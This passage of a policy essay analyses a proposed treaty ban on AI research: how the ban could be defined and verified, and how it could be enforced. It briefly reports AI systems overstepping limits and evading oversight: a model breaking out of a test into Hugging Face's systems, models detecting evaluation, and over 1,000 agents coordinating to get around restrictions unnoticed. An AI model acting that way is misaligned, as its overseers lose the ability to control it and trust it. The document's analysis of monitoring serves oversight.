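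Companies would also need a common test. Each now measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly the losses fall but not the losses themselves. If a regulator published a standard text, developers could train on it and get a low loss without improving the model, which might trigger the limit needlessly. They could also deliberately make their models predict the text badly. A secret test would reduce both problems, but companies would have to let the regulator run it on unreleased models.

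Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. OpenAI's Pachocki also wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements", in Kaplan's words, so the two disagree less than it may seem. Mowshowitz, too, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. A combination would be harder to game than loss alone, but it would lose much of the simplicity that made perplexity attractive as a legal limit, because a regulator would have to decide what to do when the measures conflicted.

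A limit on perplexity applies to the finished base model and doesn't restrict research. FlashAttention speeds up training without changing the perplexity a given run reaches, though a developer could use the time saved to train for longer. Automated tuning can lower perplexity, but it would break the rule only if the resulting model fell below the limit.

| Activity | Purpose or effect (Article VIII) | Capability (Sanders–Casar) | Compute (10²² and 10²⁴) | Ban on AI doing AI research | Perplexity limit |
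|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster attention algorithm | Restricted if the gain is "dramatic" | Legal | Small tests legal; large runs need a listed technique | Depends on who wrote it | Legal |
| Interpretability | Legal unless it improves training | Legal | Mostly legal | Illegal if AI does it | Legal |
| Coding assistant in an AI laboratory | Use is legal, but the work may not be | Illegal if it beats people in most domains | Running it does not count | Illegal for AI research | Illegal only if its base model crosses the limit |
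| Automated tuning | Unclear | Legal | Large searches need approval | Illegal if the software counts as AI | Legal unless the model crosses the limit |
| Medical model | Exempt if it does not advance general abilities | Legal | The largest need an exception | Legal if people develop it | Legal unless its base model crosses the limit |
| New chip design | Restricted by name | Legal | Design work does not count | Depends on who designed it and whether hardware counts | Legal |

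### When the effects appear later

Of the five definitions, only those based on purpose or effect and on who does the work restrict much research before it produces a powerful model. A definition based on effect is also hard to apply, because the effect may not be clear for years. The eight inventors of the Transformer, for example, tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. If Article VIII had been in force in 2017, an official could reasonably have exempted the work as research on a specific application. The design's advantage over older networks grew with scale, so the original experiments could not have shown how important it would become.

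The opposite mistake would be more common. Many promising ideas fail in large models, so an official who restricted them all would stop a lot of research that would never have mattered. A definition based on the purpose of the research would not require officials to predict which ideas will work, but it would also have missed the Transformer, whose inventors could truthfully say they were working on translation.

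Scher and colleagues propose letting experts update the rules. Researchers could ask the Research Controls division whether a project was legal before starting it, which would reduce the uncertainty in Article VIII. The division could also move an activity from the controlled class to the prohibited one as evidence came in. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the boundaries immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

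American drug law works similarly. Chemists used to escape bans by altering a molecule slightly, so in 1984 Congress let officials ban a new substance temporarily while they studied it. Such a ban helps because each new user still needs a supply of the drug. But if officials ban a training method after its inventors have published it, everyone who has read the paper still knows how it works. Announcing the ban would also show people which method was worth trying, much as the American government's lawsuit drew attention to the hydrogen bomb article.

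Officials could reduce this problem by reviewing research in the controlled class before publication. Under the draft, governments would also set up secure channels for scientists who accidentally make a restricted discovery. Both measures depend on scientists recognizing early that a result is important, and the example of the Transformer suggests they sometimes will not. Either country on the council could also refuse to extend an emergency change that affected its own companies.

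Lifland accepts that officials will have to make disputed judgments when they decide whether to block a model, but still prefers that to trusting companies to judge their own work. The case for an expert body is strongest for large training runs, where inspectors can compare the code with a list of approved techniques, and weaker for small experiments. About half of the inventions Barnett catalogued took at most about a tenth of the operations at which the list begins to apply. A prosecutor in such a case would have to persuade a court that an experiment on a few chips would have "significantly" improved models thousands of times larger.

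## Could violations be detected?

Before a prosecutor can argue about what an experiment would have led to, somebody has to find out that it took place. In June 2026, Scher listed 28 mechanisms for checking on restricted AI research. He considered three kinds of violator:

- a secret state project with excellent security and perhaps a hidden data centre
- a well-known organisation, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is very capable but generally obeys the law
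- academics and others with few resources, who may break the rules out of conviction

Of the 28 mechanisms, eight are meant to find secret projects, twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five check what declared chips are doing, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading. Scher concedes that five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense, because they discourage violations without revealing them. One of these is a public order from a country's leaders to stay out of secret projects and report them. In 1973 the director of the CIA, James Schlesinger, ordered staff to report anything the agency had done outside its charter, and the replies filled about 700 pages.

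Article IX of MIRI's draft treaty contains an earlier, shorter list of measures. Each government would choose an agency to keep in touch with researchers whose work is close to restricted research, explain the rules and penalise violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research, and an interviewee's own government could send an observer to prevent misconduct. The treaty body could also track where such people work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues cite a gentler precedent for the tracking, an international centre that from 1994 kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects so that they had less reason to sell their skills.

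In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher called the research ban one of the plan's weak points because it looked hard to verify. He described the proposed methods as "a kitchen sink approach".

Eight of the 28 mechanisms, grouped into six kinds below, cover most of what inspectors could hope to see:

| Mechanism | What it observes | Secret state project | Known company | Academic with few resources |
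|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower rewards | What insiders know | Possible, but dangerous for the insider | Good | Poor if the person works alone |
| Intelligence gathering | Messages, payments, purchases and buildings | The best available method | Good | Poor, unless the person publishes |
| Interviews and inspections | People's accounts, records and premises | Needs the government's cooperation | Good | Good once there is a suspect |
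| Automated code review | Code, experiment logs and documents | None | Good | None, unless the person has declared the work |
| Review of training runs | The methods used in large runs | Only on monitored chips | Good | Only on monitored chips |
| Monitoring of AI use | Requests to AI systems and their answers | Only on monitored chips | Good | Only on monitored chips |

### Insiders who report

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects. An insider can explain what an experiment is for, which satellites can't show. His model is the SEC, the American securities regulator, which lets informants stay anonymous and pays them 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects from violators. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

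The chance of a report depends on how many people know. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4 (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). If each of them had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or 94 percent. For a project with five people, it would be 5 percent. Even the 94 percent figure is probably too high, because people in a group often keep quiet together, like the dozens who knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing.

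Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but of "unclear effectiveness", because their success depends heavily on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. They also expect fewer human witnesses as AI takes over engineering work, though people would still have to lead the organisation and maintain the data centre. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could undo that training, but whoever did so might also inform on the project.

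Rewards based on fines work best against companies, which can pay large fines. The Senate passed a bill offering such rewards in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). It would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 percent of any resulting penalty, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication. Several smuggling cases reported in 2024 involved shipments worth more than $100 million each, so the rewards could be large.

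But IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, an issue brief from an AI policy think tank, points out that smugglers often use small resellers abroad. American officials may be unable to fine these firms, or the firms may be too poor to pay, which leaves an informant with little to gain. A research ban would have the same problem, because a secret state project would pay no fine and a university researcher could pay only a small one. Governments would therefore have to pay rewards from public money. Scher and colleagues mention financial rewards only as a possible addition to their draft, because a government may see such rewards as payment for betraying one's country.

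The draft treaty concentrates on protecting informants. Governments would have to offer informants and their families asylum or similar protection and help them travel safely. Confidentiality agreements could not prevent anyone from reporting a violation, and mistreating an informant would violate the treaty. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has no such provisions, so a scientist who exposes a secret weapons programme depends for protection on the laws of the country that runs it.

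American law does not yet give whistleblowers at AI companies much protection. In August, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reported that two proposals for AI-specific federal protection were still before Congress, along with a broader draft bill. Existing laws for private-sector workers mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many dangerous things an AI company might do are legal. The paper gives the example of the OpenAI model that broke out of a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and warned the government.

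California's law covers warnings about AI safety only if the risk is catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A ban would partly help, since an employee who reported forbidden research would be reporting a crime. But the employee would still have to judge whether the research was forbidden, which is difficult under wording as loose as Article VIII's. The pending federal proposals would help by protecting anyone whose belief was reasonable, even if it was mistaken.

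### Intelligence, interviews and inspections

Intelligence agencies can look for a secret project without its owner's consent by intercepting messages, recruiting informants, photographing buildings and tracing payments. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) thought that governments could start tracing payments within a year, because a secret AI project might leave a substantial money trail. International nuclear inspectors already depend on help from intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than discovering them itself.

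Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 forbade each side to interfere with the satellites and similar equipment the other used for monitoring. MIRI's draft adopts this rule and also forbids deliberate concealment.

Intelligence agencies can also be badly wrong. Scher cites a 2004 British government review as a source on the methods used to find secret weapons programmes. The review covers successes, such as the exposure of the nuclear smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan in Pakistan, but its main subject is the flawed intelligence about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons before the 2003 invasion.

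Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than those programmes. Chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and it needs relatively few chips. Agencies would probably notice a project with hundreds of staff, and would easily find people who openly defied the ban and published their results. The IAEA already reads scientific papers for signs of undeclared nuclear work. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few careful people with ordinary equipment might leave nothing to find.

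Once agencies have a suspect, inspectors can ask questions. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility, and a treaty on AI could copy that right. Baker and colleagues question how well interviews would work against people who can lie convincingly. Scher suggests research into better lie detectors, although he notes that scientists have not shown existing ones to be reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better detectors, because governments could abuse them.

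Records may be more useful than researchers' answers to questions. Researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and results, so a search of their computers could turn up evidence long after an experiment ended. Scher proposes international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted. This would prevent a government from going easy on its own laboratories, and it would also stop foreign inspectors from searching wherever they liked.

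The model for inspecting suspicious buildings is again the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No country has used this power since the treaty took effect in 1997. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would get access within 24 hours, but no country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

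The draft also gives a suspected country more power to block inspections than the chemical weapons treaty does. The draft's Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it. But other governments would probably treat a veto under the draft as a sign of guilt.

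### Reading a company's code

Declared organisations are much easier to check because inspectors know where they are and can demand access. Scher would prefer to have an AI system read all their code, experiment logs and research documents for signs of restricted work. The system would report only what human inspectors needed to know, such as that a program contained a new training algorithm, and keep the details private.

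Software companies already use automated tools, including AI, to look for bugs and security holes, and engineers could adapt some of them to detect violations. But nobody has shown that such a tool can enforce a research ban. Inspectors would need proof that the tool had checked all the relevant code and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged it.

The definition of restricted research may be a bigger problem than the software. As the Transformer shows, a reviewer who recognizes that an algorithm is new may still be unable to tell whether it improves training enough for Article VIII to restrict it. An AI reviewer would probably have to flag every new method and leave the decision to people.

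Code review would mostly catch honest mistakes and careless employees. Scher would add human auditors to catch more deliberate violations. The United States has kept full-time government inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978, normally two at each, who watch daily operations and read the logs. An AI company that had switched from research to selling existing models could have similar inspectors.

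Scher also suggests that companies register research plans in advance, much as Japan will require for work on edited embryos. A company that did restricted research would then find it hard to claim that it had misunderstood the rules, because either the authorities had approved the plan by mistake or the company had avoided registering it, which would be a clear offence. A cheaper measure is to have at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no restricted research is under way. Scher thinks this would be ineffective against a highly competent violator.

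Inspectors could also test a company's AI models for unexplained improvements, since a model should not become much more capable if compute and methods have stayed the same. But scientists cannot yet predict capability well from what goes into a model, and some models detect when they are being tested. A surprising score would therefore justify a closer look but not prove a violation.

### Checking what the chips do

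A secret group might discover a better training method on a few chips, but it would need many more chips to build a frontier model with it. If inspectors monitored nearly all the large clusters, they could check every big training run for unfamiliar methods. Comparing the code with the draft's list of approved techniques would be simpler than ordinary code review. Inspectors would often miss the forbidden research itself, but they could stop anyone from using its results on monitored chips.

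Inspectors would also have to confirm that the code they saw was the code that ran. They could do this by repeating part of the work. The owner would hand over the code, the data and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. Inspectors would then pick some stages at random, rerun them on computers they trust and compare the results. If 1 percent of the stages were false, repeating 300 of them would expose at least one about 95 percent of the time. Such disclosure has a precedent in the 1991 START I treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share nearly all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights.

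The technology for verifying how AI chips are used is not ready. Baker and colleagues describe three layers of verification: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence, but that violators could probably get around all three until engineers make substantial progress. Monitoring the world's AI chips with small margins of error might take millions of devices.

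Monitoring what people ask AI systems to do has become more important since AI began doing research. Software would check requests, answers and the AI's tool use for signs of restricted work. Several AI companies already screen conversations this way for attempts to make biological weapons, and cloud providers look for customers secretly mining cryptocurrency. Scher thinks a company could fairly easily add AI research to its list of forbidden uses. It would be much harder for the company to prove to outside inspectors that it had screened everything.

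It is also easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing forbidden research. Training a large model requires its chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does. Inspectors could therefore allow only slow connections between groups of chips, which would hinder large training runs but leave ordinary services working. This limit would not stop a finished model from generating ideas for new training methods.

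Automation gives inspectors one advantage, because an AI system working on monitored chips can leave a complete record of what it wrote and tried, while a human researcher can have ideas that are never recorded. As AI does more of the research, these records could cover more of it. But the same AI could also run on unmonitored chips, and then there may be neither a log nor a human witness.

### Hidden data centres

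Scher concludes that secret data centres are the most difficult challenge. A violator could use them to test ideas and to run AI systems that come up with new ones. Today a secret project needs chips and skilled people, so agencies can look for either. If AI systems become good enough at research before a treaty takes effect, such a project may need only chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how small a data centre can be before existing methods fail to detect it. A site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents draws around 10 megawatts and has distinctive cooling equipment, so satellites can usually identify it. One automated classifier recognised all the sites above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents looks much like other commercial buildings, and one with 100 has no identifying external features.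 These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents going undetected.

There are also many more small sites than large ones to check. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, and the number above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, at 10,000 to 30,000.

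A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at half its peak 8-bit speed could perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that MIRI's draft treaty allows for a training run, in about 12 days. A cluster that satellites would probably miss could therefore break even the treaty's rule on large training runs, which is supposed to be easier to verify than its ban on research. Research is harder still to find, since about half of Barnett's 36 inventions needed no more than eight H100s.

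Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Inspectors could also benefit from the short life of AI chips, which typically stay in use for only a few years. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories that governments could monitor, so the owner of a hidden cluster would have trouble replacing them as they aged. But better training methods would help the owner by letting the old chips do more.

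Baker and colleagues are more optimistic, but they studied an easier task. They concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of chips running for months. They did not try to cover small experiments. Scher did, and remains "uncertain about how easy it will be", seeing reasons for both optimism and pessimism.

### A hundred violations in a million jobs

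Even where inspectors can monitor the chips, they may have trouble telling violations from ordinary work. Suppose they monitor a million computing jobs, of which 100 break the ban. Their software catches 99 percent of violations and wrongly flags only 1 percent of legal jobs, which would be very good for such a vague offence. It finds 99 of the 100 violations, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 legal jobs. The share of alarms that are real is

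99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98 percent

or about one in a hundred. If a specialist needed an hour to check each alarm, the whole batch would take about five years of full-time work.

The problem arises because violations are rare. If 10,000 of the million jobs broke the ban, about half of the jobs the same software flagged would be real violations. The better a ban worked, the larger the share of alarms that would be false. The US National Research Council described the same problem with lie detectors in 2003. Among 10,000 employees including 10 spies, a test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag nearly 1,600 loyal people.

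A second program could check the flagged cases before a person saw any of them. If it was as accurate as the first and its mistakes were entirely independent, it would flag 98 of the 99 violations and only about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. Human inspectors would then have about 200 cases to review, about half of them real violations. Scher likewise wants automated systems to protect privacy by default and to involve people only when necessary.

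In practice, the two programs would not be independent, because current AI systems tend to make similar mistakes and would often flag the same legal experiments. If the second program repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 would remain. Violators would also try to make their work look ordinary once they knew about the monitoring, so the 99 percent detection rate would probably fall.

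Some researchers would set off more false alarms than others. Somebody who trains a weather model is unlikely to set one off, but somebody who makes medical models cheaper to train, or studies how a language model works to make it safer, uses many of the same methods as a violator. If the authorities stopped every flagged job until an inspector had checked it, these researchers would lose the most time, and some would move to other subjects. Inspectors could instead stop only the large jobs and let small ones continue during the check, since a few more days of a small experiment would rarely matter.

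### The cost to privacy

The mechanisms differ greatly in how much they intrude. Scher considers whistleblower channels minimally invasive, because an official learns only what an informant chooses to report. At the other extreme, his list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices and secure workplaces that ban personal phones. Code review would expose companies' trade secrets, and monitoring of AI use would cover conversations about people's health, legal problems or politics.

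Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that inspectors could leak what they learn. Well-meaning officials could also do damage by applying the rules badly. Software that searches every conversation for forbidden AI research could, with a small change, search for criticism of the government, and the people it monitored might never know.

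Baker and colleagues propose several safeguards. Engineers could build systems that confirm a rule is being followed without revealing the underlying code or data. Where a monitoring device could also switch off chips, several parties should have to agree before anyone used that function. Authorities should monitor only very large clusters, so that the rules don't affect universities, small companies or private individuals.

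That last safeguard would be hard to keep under a research ban. Scher argues that monitoring for forbidden experiments would have to be widespread to work well, because research needs so few chips. A regime that checked only large clusters would intrude on a few dozen companies and miss much of the research. To catch more of it, the regime would also have to check small clusters, which would mean watching thousands of laboratories and businesses that had never worked on frontier AI.

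Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their plan, but expect greater danger without it. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear research. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries.

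Scher and colleagues' comparison is persuasive only to someone who already thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty. To anyone who doubts that, the surveillance is a definite harm with a speculative benefit. They also argue that delay would make the choice worse, because watching data centres would no longer be enough if methods improved until ordinary home computers could train dangerous models. They are unsure whether governments could monitor home computers at all, and consider such monitoring morally undesirable even if it is possible.

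## Could a ban be enforced?

If inspectors find a violation, a government's options depend on whether the violator is a person, a company or another state.

### Deterring individuals

A court can imprison a researcher who breaks the ban, but the penalty is mainly meant to deter others. In the 18th century Cesare Beccaria argued that a moderate punishment makes a stronger impression than a cruel one if it is certain to follow. Daniel Nagin, who studies crime policy at Carnegie Mellon University, narrowed this claim after reviewing the modern evidence in 2013. *Deterrence*, his later summary of that work, says that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

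California's "three strikes" law is one of the better tests of whether severe penalties deter crime, because a third serious conviction can bring 25 years or more in prison. People with two such convictions were arrested about 20 percent less often than similar people with one. That is a moderate effect for an enormous penalty, and the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have. In Florida, offending hardly fell when people turned 18 and became liable to adult sentences. But in a randomized trial, the imminent threat of even a short jail term led many people who owed court fines to pay. A review by Tyler (2024) ranks the speed of punishment between certainty and severity as a deterrent.

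Durlauf and Nagin compare policies by their expected sentence, the probability of punishment multiplied by its length. A 5 percent chance of 20 years in prison is an expected sentence of one year, while a 50 percent chance of three years is an expected sentence of 18 months. If the chance of punishment stayed at 5 percent, legislators would need a 30-year sentence to reach the same 18 months.

The difference grows when we include other losses. Nagin suggests that disgrace and lost income may be much worse for an offender than the sentence, and these can begin with the arrest. If a researcher considers a ruined career as bad as five years in prison, the expected penalties become 1.25 years (0.05 × 25) and four years (0.5 × 8).

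Long prison sentences would deter small groups the least, because they are the hardest to detect. By contrast, if a secret project as large as GPT-4's had a 94 percent chance of exposure, a three-year sentence would give its members an expected penalty of about 2.8 years.

Nagin's evidence comes mostly from theft, gun crime and similar offences, and AI researchers may respond differently. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US Justice Department's research arm, the NIJ, says harsher penalties deter little partly because offenders don't know what the penalties are. Researchers at an AI company would know the penalties, and most have well-paid careers to lose. But someone who expects superintelligence to cure all diseases or make its inventor immensely rich might accept almost any risk of prison. He Jiankui was proposing new embryo research within two years of leaving prison, though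 he kept it within the law.

Police could raise the chance of catching violators without monitoring more computers. Scher suggests sting operations, in which officers pose as recruiters for a secret AI project or as customers who want to rent chips for one. A researcher who received a real offer could then never be sure it was not a trap. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as the United States did with German rocket engineers after the Second World War.

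AI agents would make a ban harder to enforce because the threat of prison does not deter them. Courts would have to hold the people who run the agents responsible, even for actions those people did not request. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents worked together in July 2026 to get around the company's restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. If agents like these discovered a forbidden training method on their own, prosecutors might be unable to prove that anyone had intended it. Legislators could punish negligence instead, which would give companies a reason to watch their agents more closely.

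Scher estimates that criminalization would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its pre-treaty level. Top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, so the equivalent of 50 to 500 people would remain. The estimate is an informal guess based on the usual reasons people and companies obey the law and on the likelihood that investors would withdraw. Scher calls it speculative and sensitive to whether people believe the law will be enforced.

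If progress in training methods were proportional to effort, the guess would imply a large slowdown. At the historical rate of threefold a year, methods become ten times more efficient in about two years. The same gain would take 21 years with a tenth of the effort and 210 years with a hundredth. But progress would probably fall less than effort, because researchers often duplicate one another's work and the most determined would be the most likely to continue. AI agents could also replace some of the people who left.

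Critics of research bans object that researchers who continue will work in secret, with nobody checking their precautions. Jennifer Doudna raised the same concern about gene editing. Supporters can reply that a secret group cannot recruit openly, publish or raise money from ordinary investors, so it would work more slowly. Both arguments are probably right, so a ban could reduce the number of dangerous projects while making each remaining one more dangerous.

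### Speech, universities and political abuse

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require governments to stop people from doing, publishing or teaching prohibited research. In the United States, the limits on publishing and teaching would face First Amendment challenges, since courts have treated source code as speech and have never settled whether the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons information is constitutional. The treaty would also restrict what professors could discuss with their students.

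Scher and colleagues point out that American law already limits some technical speech. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can forbid a patent applicant from publishing or even using the invention. They have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography alone. Export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a laboratory may need a licence before a foreign colleague can join a project.

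Both laws are narrower than a ban on AI research would be. Secrecy orders apply to patent applicants, and export licences apply to listed technologies. A legislature could reduce the constitutional problem by banning experiments but not papers, because courts generally give governments more room to regulate conduct than speech. A theorist could then publish an untested idea, but nobody could legally train a model to test it. That law would be easier to defend in court but less effective, since anyone who read the paper could run the experiment abroad or in secret.

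Apart from the burden of surveillance, a ban could be abused for political ends. A government that wanted to silence a scientist could use a vague offence with a long sentence. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity, the category that covers extermination and enslavement. Prosecutors could charge a critic who worked on machine learning, and foreign governments would find it hard to tell whether the charge was brought in good faith.

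A researcher whose project the treaty body had approved in advance would have a strong defence in a fair court. Approval would help much less in a country without fair courts, where the danger of abuse is greatest.

### Companies and their suppliers

A frontier AI company is easier to punish than a hidden researcher. It has offices, bank accounts and known managers, and it needs investors, electricity and thousands of chips. A government can order any of the company's suppliers to stop dealing with it.

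The summary of their bill that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September 2026 set a maximum of 20 years in prison for violating or trying to get around the ban or the pause. It compared this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the government could force them to dissolve. The bill was introduced three weeks later. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report on the introduced version, mentions prison terms of up to 20 years "in some cases" but not dissolution.

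Forced dissolution may be too harsh to be a credible threat. In 2002 a criminal conviction destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had about 28,000 employees in the United States, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Prosecutors have since often settled with large companies to avoid a similar result. They might hesitate even more over an AI company whose models run in hospitals and banks. By Nagin's reasoning, a smaller penalty would deter better if prosecutors were willing to use it. A dissolved company's staff would also keep their knowledge, and a court would have to decide who got its models.

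The bill's licensing rules could matter more than its punishments. Stan reports that after the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Roll Call reports that companies would also need the department's final approval before releasing a system to the public. Regulators can refuse a charter without proving a crime, and customers and lenders can easily check whether a company has one.

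Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September 2026, and Congress had not passed it by early December. Fortune thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Reuters reported that the Democrats won the midterm elections in November, but bills expire when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one. Several employees of leading AI companies support it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

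The bill would apply only to the United States, and Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Their objection has merit, since Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Companies could also move staff and chips abroad. The bill's sponsors answer that the United States should seek international agreements and use export controls at the same time. A domestic law could make an American offer to China more believable, but it would also give China less reason to make concessions in return.

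Chips are the strongest choke point. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on these chips, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory they need. A government could cut off a violator's supply through these few firms, though China is developing its own supply chain. This would work slowly, because the violator could keep using its existing chips for several years. Under the draft treaty, authorities could also require chips to have a remote off switch.

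Governments could also restrict the construction of data centres. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a separate bill to stop new AI data centres until regulations covered the approval of AI products, job losses and other concerns. The industry's Data Center Coalition objected that a moratorium would limit internet capacity and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Officials could enforce a moratorium through building permits, but this would not affect research in existing data centres.

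A researcher without chips can rent them from a cloud provider, but the provider can refuse the customer or end the contract. Providers of AI models can refuse to help with restricted research, much as Anthropic briefly limited Claude's help to outsiders building frontier models. Neither measure would stop someone who owns sixteen chips and has downloaded a capable open model. Scher discusses restricting chips to approved models, but the closest precedent is copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record.

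Closing frontier laboratories would also interrupt safety research, much of which takes place there. Some researchers hope to use advanced AI to work out how to make even more advanced AI safe. If that is the best route, a ban could delay the knowledge needed to end it, because Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after safety researchers had a record of success spanning several years. They reply that the first systems able to do such research might be untrustworthy or too weak to solve the problem. Work on existing models could continue, as long as it did not lead to better training methods. How much would be lost depends on whether today's models are similar enough to the dangerous ones that researchers could learn to control the dangerous ones by studying them, and nobody can yet test that.

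### What companies already have to do

Neither the federal government nor the three states with the best-known AI safety laws ban AI self-improvement research. The federal rules are voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports on the deadlines under an accord that President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to the first deadline. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the main state duties, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers Illinois's audits.

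| Rule | Legal force | Main duties for large AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
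| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding from the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

A company could hand all its research to AI agents and still comply with these state laws, as long as it published its framework, reported incidents and passed its audits. New York's requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they would not cover a small group with a new training method. The maximum fine for a first violation in New York is $1 million, less than a day's revenue for a company of that size.

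The accord and the state laws could still make a later ban easier to enforce. Auditors would already know the companies' systems, and staff would be used to reporting incidents. The published frameworks also put companies' promises on record. Sanders's office says that Meta had promised to "stop development" and OpenAI to "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely, and that Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The office argues that none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep its word. But each company decides when its conditions have been met, so outsiders can rarely prove that it has broken a promise. Casar said that no other industry works by relying on companies' own tolerance for risk.

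### Stopping another state

No court can imprison a government. Under the draft treaty, the pressure on a country suspected of a violation would rise in steps:

1. Another government raises its concern. The suspected country has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.
2. The treaty's Executive Council collects documents, holds closed technical meetings or orders an inspection.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.
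4. Other countries restrict trade, assets and visas, or appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. As a last resort, they sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its AI hardware by military force.

In an emergency, a country could go directly to the last step, an attack, without the council's permission. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, limit harm to civilians, and stop once the danger was over. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The council would review the attack afterwards.

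Scher and colleagues base this power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and many international lawyers would not accept that a training run in another country is one. Under the draft, members would agree in advance not to treat a measured strike as aggression, which is meant to avoid this problem, but countries outside the treaty would not have agreed to that.

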